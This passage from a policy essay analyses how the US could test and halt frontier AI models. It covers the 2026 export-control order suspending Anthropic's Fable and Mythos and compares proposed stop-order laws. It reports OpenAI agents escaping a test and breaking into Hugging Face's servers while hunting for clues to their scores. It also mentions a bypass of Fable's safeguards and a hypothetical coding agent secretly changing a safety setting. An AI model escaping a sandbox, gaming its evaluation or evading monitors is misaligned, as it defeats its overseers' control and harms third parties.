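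One argument for the move is that officials who work near the president's advisers have a better chance of getting their attention. CAISI tested Anthropic's model days before the government effectively took it offline in June, but its results seem to have had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers and cabinet members. The British institute benefits from similar connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and the institute appears to have more influence across government than CAISI does.

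Access to leaders becomes a problem when they can change or suppress a finding. The Associated Press reports that some critics fear this at CAISI, although nobody has shown that the White House altered a test result. Outsiders could more easily check for interference if the centre still published its assessments. A sensible arrangement would let testers brief the White House directly and require them to release an unclassified version of the same findings soon afterwards.

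### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

For most of a century, Congress protected some agencies by allowing the president to remove their leaders only for causes such as neglect of duty. A commission like the one ControlAI proposes would have relied on this protection, because a commissioner's fixed term means little if the president can end it at any time.

Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 because their service did not fit his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissals by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld the commissioners' protection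 from dismissal without cause.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains which powers the Court counted as executive: making binding rules for private parties, deciding cases against them within the agency, and suing in federal court on behalf of the United States. An AI regulator that licensed models or fined developers would use at least some of these powers. A president could therefore almost certainly remove its leaders at will, even if Congress passed a law forbidding it. The ruling also weakens the 1974 reform. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey's Executor* (2026) notes that the dissent lists the NRC and the SEC among the agencies whose protections are now in doubt.

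The Federal Reserve may be an exception. On the same day, the Court decided *Trump v. Cook* by five votes to four. According to Ballotpedia, the ruling left in place an injunction that keeps Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, in office while her lawsuit continues. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' protection from removal, while National Law Review considers the constitutional question unsettled. An AI agency would gain little either way, because the exception depends on the Federal Reserve's historical link to the country's first national banks.

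A body with fewer powers might keep its protection. The Court accepted that some offices exercise no executive power, and cited *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 case that allowed officials outside the president's control to gather and publish information. Congress could try to protect an office that only tested models and reported the results. It could also put the office in the legislative branch alongside the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves for 15 years and does not answer to the president. A separate official whom the president could remove would decide whether to block a model. This is probably the most promising way to keep the science independent under current law. But the office might struggle to get access to models, because a court might treat the power to force companies to hand them over as executive.

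The Court's ruling did not decide whether a president may directly dismiss officials whom an agency head appoints. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the opinion's wording was broad enough to raise doubts about civil servants too, although other precedents protect them. A president who could dismiss staff directly might influence the agency's findings by firing whoever wrote an unwelcome test report, without removing the agency's leaders.

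### Protections that could still work

Congress can still decide how an agency makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or more than a simple majority of votes. If an AI commission had five members, three of them from the president's party, and needed four votes to act, those three would have to persuade at least one member of the other party.

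The president could respond by dismissing the two minority members and leaving their seats empty, as he did at the FTC. The remaining three could not reach four votes, so the commission could not act. The dismissals would then allow the release of every model under review if the law let developers proceed after a missed deadline, or block them all if it made developers wait. A quorum rule has a similar weakness, so with either rule Congress would need to consider what happens when the commission fails to act.

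Multi-member boards and staggered terms still have some value, because a president has to dismiss several people in public to take full control and the Senate has to confirm their replacements. The main loss is that members can no longer count on keeping their jobs if they refuse an improper request.

Congress would probably also have difficulty taking powers back. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, pointed out that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced his control over regulation. If Congress was willing to trust the current president with the power to block models but was unsure about the next one, it could make the power expire after a few years unless Congress voted to renew it.

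An inspector general could investigate whether officials had pressured testers, but the president can remove inspectors general too, which weakens this check. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required.

A legal duty to publish may be more durable, since the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for agencies. The law could give the body 60 days to release a summary of each evaluation, with a list of any changes that people outside the testing team requested. Officials could still remove secrets, but if they quietly stopped publishing, as CAISI did, they would be breaking the law, and outsiders could sue for the missing reports. The AEC finally released its papers on reactor accidents in 1973, after lawyers threatened to sue under the Freedom of Information Act.

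## Who may order a stop, and what limits that power?

Even an office that tests models well and publishes its findings may lack the authority to stop one. In June 2026 the Commerce Secretary used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models offline within hours. Later proposals would give the authority to stop a model to the Homeland Security Secretary or a federal judge.

A law on stop orders must specify what event or danger allows an order, who decides, how strong the evidence must be, how long the order lasts and what must physically stop. It must also give the developer a way to appeal and set a penalty for disobeying. These choices depend on one another. For example, weak evidence might justify halting a model for three days but not for a year.

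### What has to stop

Public use is the easiest thing to stop, because developers run most of their models in data centres they own or rent and can refuse new requests within minutes. A stop may cause more trouble for their customers. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's advice to companies after the June order, warns that coding tools, sales platforms and AI agents may send requests to a model in the background. A hospital could depend on a model without knowing it, so an order should allow for a fallback, such as an earlier version of the model.

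Developers can stop and restart training because they regularly save copies of the unfinished model. The main loss is chip time. In a 29-day run on 10,000 chips, a week's stop would lose the developer 70,000 chip-days, about a quarter of the run's total. The developer could reduce the loss by using the chips for other work.

Internal use is harder to stop completely, because staff may be running many copies of a model, and an order that covers only customers' access would leave those copies running. The developer can't recall copies that outsiders have downloaded or stolen. The government could tell cloud companies not to run them, but it could not find everyone with a suitable computer.

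The developers' own pauses in August and September 2026 suggest that they can stop these activities separately. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had more broadly paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

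A developer can therefore halt one kind of training or testing without shutting down the company, and may be able to restart within weeks. This is good evidence that narrow, short orders are practical, but weaker evidence about forced stops. The companies chose the timing and scope of their own pauses, and a company that disagreed with an order would have a reason to interpret it narrowly.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

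Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic offered Fable to the general public with safeguards against hacking, and gave a smaller group access to Mythos with some of those safeguards lifted. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the requirement covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

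The letter gave no basis for the restrictions and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so by midnight it had disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

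The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence. The bureau doesn't have to publish a draft rule or invite comments first. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal framework plausible on its face, particularly for the model weights, but doubts that using a model remotely counts as exporting it. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, because the existing rules had not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over the internet.

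Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. The letter cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter's restrictions covered foreigners of every nationality. Fable's users get answers to their questions but never see the weights or source code, and the bureau has said that potential access alone does not "release" a technology. Commerce could reply that a foreign developer can copy a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. The essay counters that the bureau's rules leave out the finished form of ordinary software, even though experts can sometimes work out the source code from it.

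Most of the government's reasons became public afterwards. David Sacks said that Anthropic had refused either to fix the weakness that another company had found in Fable's safeguards or to withdraw the model. Rozenshtein notes that the other company was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Sacks said the weakness was serious enough to help someone operate a cyberweapon. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call (S&P Global, 2026).

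Anthropic replied that exploiting the weakness had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It had received only verbal evidence. It argued that no developer could release anything new if officials recalled every model with such a narrow weakness.

Other critics shared Sexton's suspicion that officials were punishing the company. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company tried to keep them out of autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. His uncertainty seems justified, because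 officials may have found a real danger in a model made by a company they disliked, and outsiders can't judge how much each consideration mattered without the evidence.

The department relaxed the order in stages. About two weeks after the first letter, it let named organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos, as Tech Policy Press reported. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models, which had been offline for 18 days. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Bove (2026). Anthropic agreed to look for security problems proactively (DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters).

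Two features of the order were especially unsuited to an AI emergency. It locked out foreign researchers whom Anthropic might have needed to repair the safeguards. It also did not restrict training or internal use by American staff, so it would have done little about a model trying to escape its developer's control.

### A department's order or a judge's

Representative Ted Lieu thinks the June episode shows why Congress should write a procedure in advance. In *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026), he objects that Washington had to improvise with a trade law that offered no steps between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July, he and Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would require large developers to be able to cut off single accounts, stop a model from answering requests, or shut it down. The Homeland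 Security Secretary, acting through the head of CISA, could order any of these after an incident. In late November the bill was still in committee.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed in October, would leave the decision to stop a model to a court. According to Baker Botts's summary, outside evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model.

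| | Export-control letter of June 2026 | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Concern about safeguards; no published threshold | An incident, such as loss of control, interference with a shutdown, hiding from monitors, or unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or costs at least $100 million | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
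| Decision-maker | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Federal judge in Washington, at Commerce's request |
| Proof | No stated standard | The Secretary "determines" that an incident occurred | Commerce has to persuade the judge |
| Time limit | None; Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days | None | Up to the judge |
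| Appeal | A licence application, negotiation or a lawsuit | To the Secretary within 48 hours, with the order still in force; to a federal appeals court within 60 days | To a higher court |
| Penalty | Civil and criminal | Up to $20 million a day | Contempt of court |
| What must stop | Access by foreign nationals; in practice, all public access | Particular accounts, public access or the whole system; training is not listed | Development, internal use or release |

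The Kill Switch Act allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, although Lieu describes it as a power over models that pose a catastrophic risk. If testers found that a model could disable a water system, the Secretary would still have to wait for an incident. But the incident could be quite small, because the definition includes a model that hides an action from a monitor or pursues a goal its developer didn't intend. A coding agent that secretly changed a safety setting to finish its work might qualify. The order would have to be proportionate, but a Secretary with many minor incidents to choose from could still pursue some companies and ignore others.

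The bill might also not cover the attack on Hugging Face, which increased support for it. An incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began in a test, so Broadband Breakfast questions whether the bill would apply. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents reached another company's servers, since the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. Congress could resolve this by excluding only what a model does inside the sandbox.

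A second obstacle is the requirement that a company have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. OpenAI had not released the research model behind most of the attack, so it had earned nothing from selling it. Read literally, the rule would also exclude a new public model until the year after its launch. Homeland Security could correct this in its annual update of the definitions, but it would be safer for the bill itself to count the company's total AI revenue.

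The maximum fine of $20 million a day would hurt smaller companies much more than larger ones. A company that earns $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, could not pay it for long. One that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, might decide that keeping its model running was worth the fine. The bill would let the government check compliance through audits, remote data or inspections, which would at least make it hard for such a company to disobey in secret.

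Anthropic's draft bill handles some of these problems better. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, says a court could halt a developer's internal use of a model, and developers would have to report any model that broke out and gained access to outside systems. thezvi quotes Cimino's defence in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and considers the power over internal use a big improvement.

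The draft's high threshold has drawn more criticism. Cimino says that the threshold comes from California law and that the company is open to revising it. thezvi objects that an event like the Hugging Face intrusion would not trigger anything without 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That slightly overstates the problem, because the draft requires only a risk of such harm. A lawyer could argue that agents able to break into Hugging Face might do far worse elsewhere, but would also have to show that this was foreseeable and near. That would be difficult while the agents were only looking for clues about their scores. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that large-scale fraud would not count.

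The standard of proof could matter as much as the threshold. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi reproduces the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's criticism of the bill. According to Calvin, Commerce would have to explain in detail why no alternative would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would not have to defer to its reasoning. The judge would also have to weigh the harm a halt would do to the developer. Much of the evidence would probably come from an evaluator chosen and paid by the developer.

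The Commerce Secretary might also be able to bypass the judge by using export controls, which Commerce administers. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft would prohibit every other federal agency from halting a model on its own, but Cimino says it would not replace export controls. If he is right, a Secretary who expected to lose in court could send another letter like the one in June.

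Other proposals would allow an order before any harm occurs. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The SAFE AI Act's emergency power would also depend on a danger rather than an incident. Ya Libnan's *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that Senate negotiators in September discussed letting the government block unsafe models and allowing companies to challenge the decision in federal court.

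### Whether a court would be too slow

OpenAI's agents were online for three days before they began running code on Hugging Face's machines. If an evaluator had noticed the escape on the first day and taken the full 72 hours that Anthropic's draft allows, the warning would have reached the Commerce Department as the attack began, and the department would then have had to prepare its case. thezvi concludes that the government should be able to take a model down first and argue about it later, because losing control of an advanced model might be irreversible.

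Courts can act faster than this timetable suggests. Cimino compares the draft with the law on dangerous workplaces, under which the Labor Secretary can ask a judge to restrain an imminent danger. The judge can issue a temporary order without first hearing from the employer, though it lasts at most five days. A similar order against an AI model might take only hours to obtain, which is probably less time than it would take to write a detailed determination that rules out every alternative.

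Even a Secretary who can act alone may be too slow to stop agents that copy themselves or attack another company within minutes. Developers therefore need automatic controls and staff with authority to halt a run at once. A government order is more useful afterwards, when it can stop a developer from restarting too soon and make sure that no other copies of the model are still running.

### How an official could abuse the power

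The fear that officials would reward friends and punish critics applies to stop orders as much as to approvals. In one article, the Center for American Progress imagines a president who blocks one company's model while allowing a rival's in which his family has invested. It also accepts that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

The person who sets the conditions for restarting a model may gain more power than the person who stops it. Suppose an official halts every leading developer and lets only one resume, on the condition that it gives the government exclusive use of its best model. The official would then control the technology without formally nationalising it. No official has done this, but a law that allows stop orders without published conditions or an end date would make it easier.

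The power can also influence companies even when no one uses it. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process for testing models. A company might accept an unreasonable request to avoid an order that could keep its main product offline for weeks, and no court would review the request.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act on emergency shutdowns, but he can see why even someone who takes safety seriously might want to limit a shutdown power if they didn't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly. thezvi suspects Anthropic is protecting its business. Either motive is possible, but the risk of abuse is real even if Anthropic would also benefit from the limits.

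### Short orders, second signatures and reports to Congress

Delay in ordering a stop is most dangerous in the first hours, while an abusive order does more damage the longer it lasts. Congress could therefore let an official order a stop at once but make the order lapse after seven days unless a judge confirmed it. One precedent is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the Attorney General authorise emergency surveillance immediately but requires an application to a special court within seven days.

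The standard of proof could rise with the length of the order. Suppose that halting a model costs $500 million a week and would prevent an attack that could cause $50 billion in damage. A one-week halt is worth its cost if the chance of the attack is above 1%. A 26-week halt costs $13 billion, so the chance would have to be above 26%. Nobody could estimate these figures precisely in an emergency, but evidence can clearly justify a short order without justifying a long one.

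Under such a rule, the June order would have lapsed on 19 June without a judge's approval. Commerce would have had to show the judge, in private if necessary, how someone had got around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic could have asked why OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was still available. The models might have returned 11 days earlier, or the government might have proved it was right to keep them offline. The law would also need to stop officials issuing a new seven-day order every week on the same evidence.

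Judges would be an imperfect check because they often defer to the government on national security and may disagree with one another. In the Pentagon's separate dispute with Anthropic, a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction against the government, while an appeals panel in Washington declined to halt the restrictions, according to MeriTalk. A sworn technical report from CAISI would give a judge stronger evidence than the competing claims of a developer and an official.

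Another option is to require two agencies to consent to a stop. The Kill Switch Act requires the Homeland Security Secretary to consult two other officials, but he could ignore their advice. In an ordinary export licence case, the departments of State, Defense and Energy review the application. Kessler said they don't have to sign off on an "is informed" letter, and the June order went out without an interagency review. A second official could catch a mistake or stop a single official with a grudge. Requiring two agencies to consent would do less to restrain a president, who can dismiss both officials if they refuse. It could also cause a dangerous delay if nobody at the second agency was available at night, so it might be better to require that agency's consent to extend an order than to issue one.

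Reports to legislators would make abuse harder to hide. The Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to tell Congress what incident led to an order and what the company had to do, but it sets no deadline. Congress could require the report within 48 hours, with a public version that explained the danger in general terms and listed the repairs that would end the order.

The congressional override that the Center for American Progress suggests may be hard to use. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't cancel an executive decision without passing a bill and presenting it to the president, who could veto it. If every order instead expired after, say, 90 days unless Congress passed a law to continue it, opponents of an order would not need to pass anything. But a justified order would also expire if Congress was too divided to act.

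These limits don't help if a president refuses to stop a dangerous model because he favours the company that made it. State courts could offer another way to stop it. In a lawsuit against OpenAI, eight states have asked for a ban on further testing of advanced models until the company has adequate safeguards, according to thezvi. Calvin warns that Anthropic's draft appears to stop states from enforcing orders that suspend a model. Cimino says Anthropic will make it clearer that states keep a role in regulating a developer's ability to shut a model down, but that ability is of little use if nobody orders the developer to use it.
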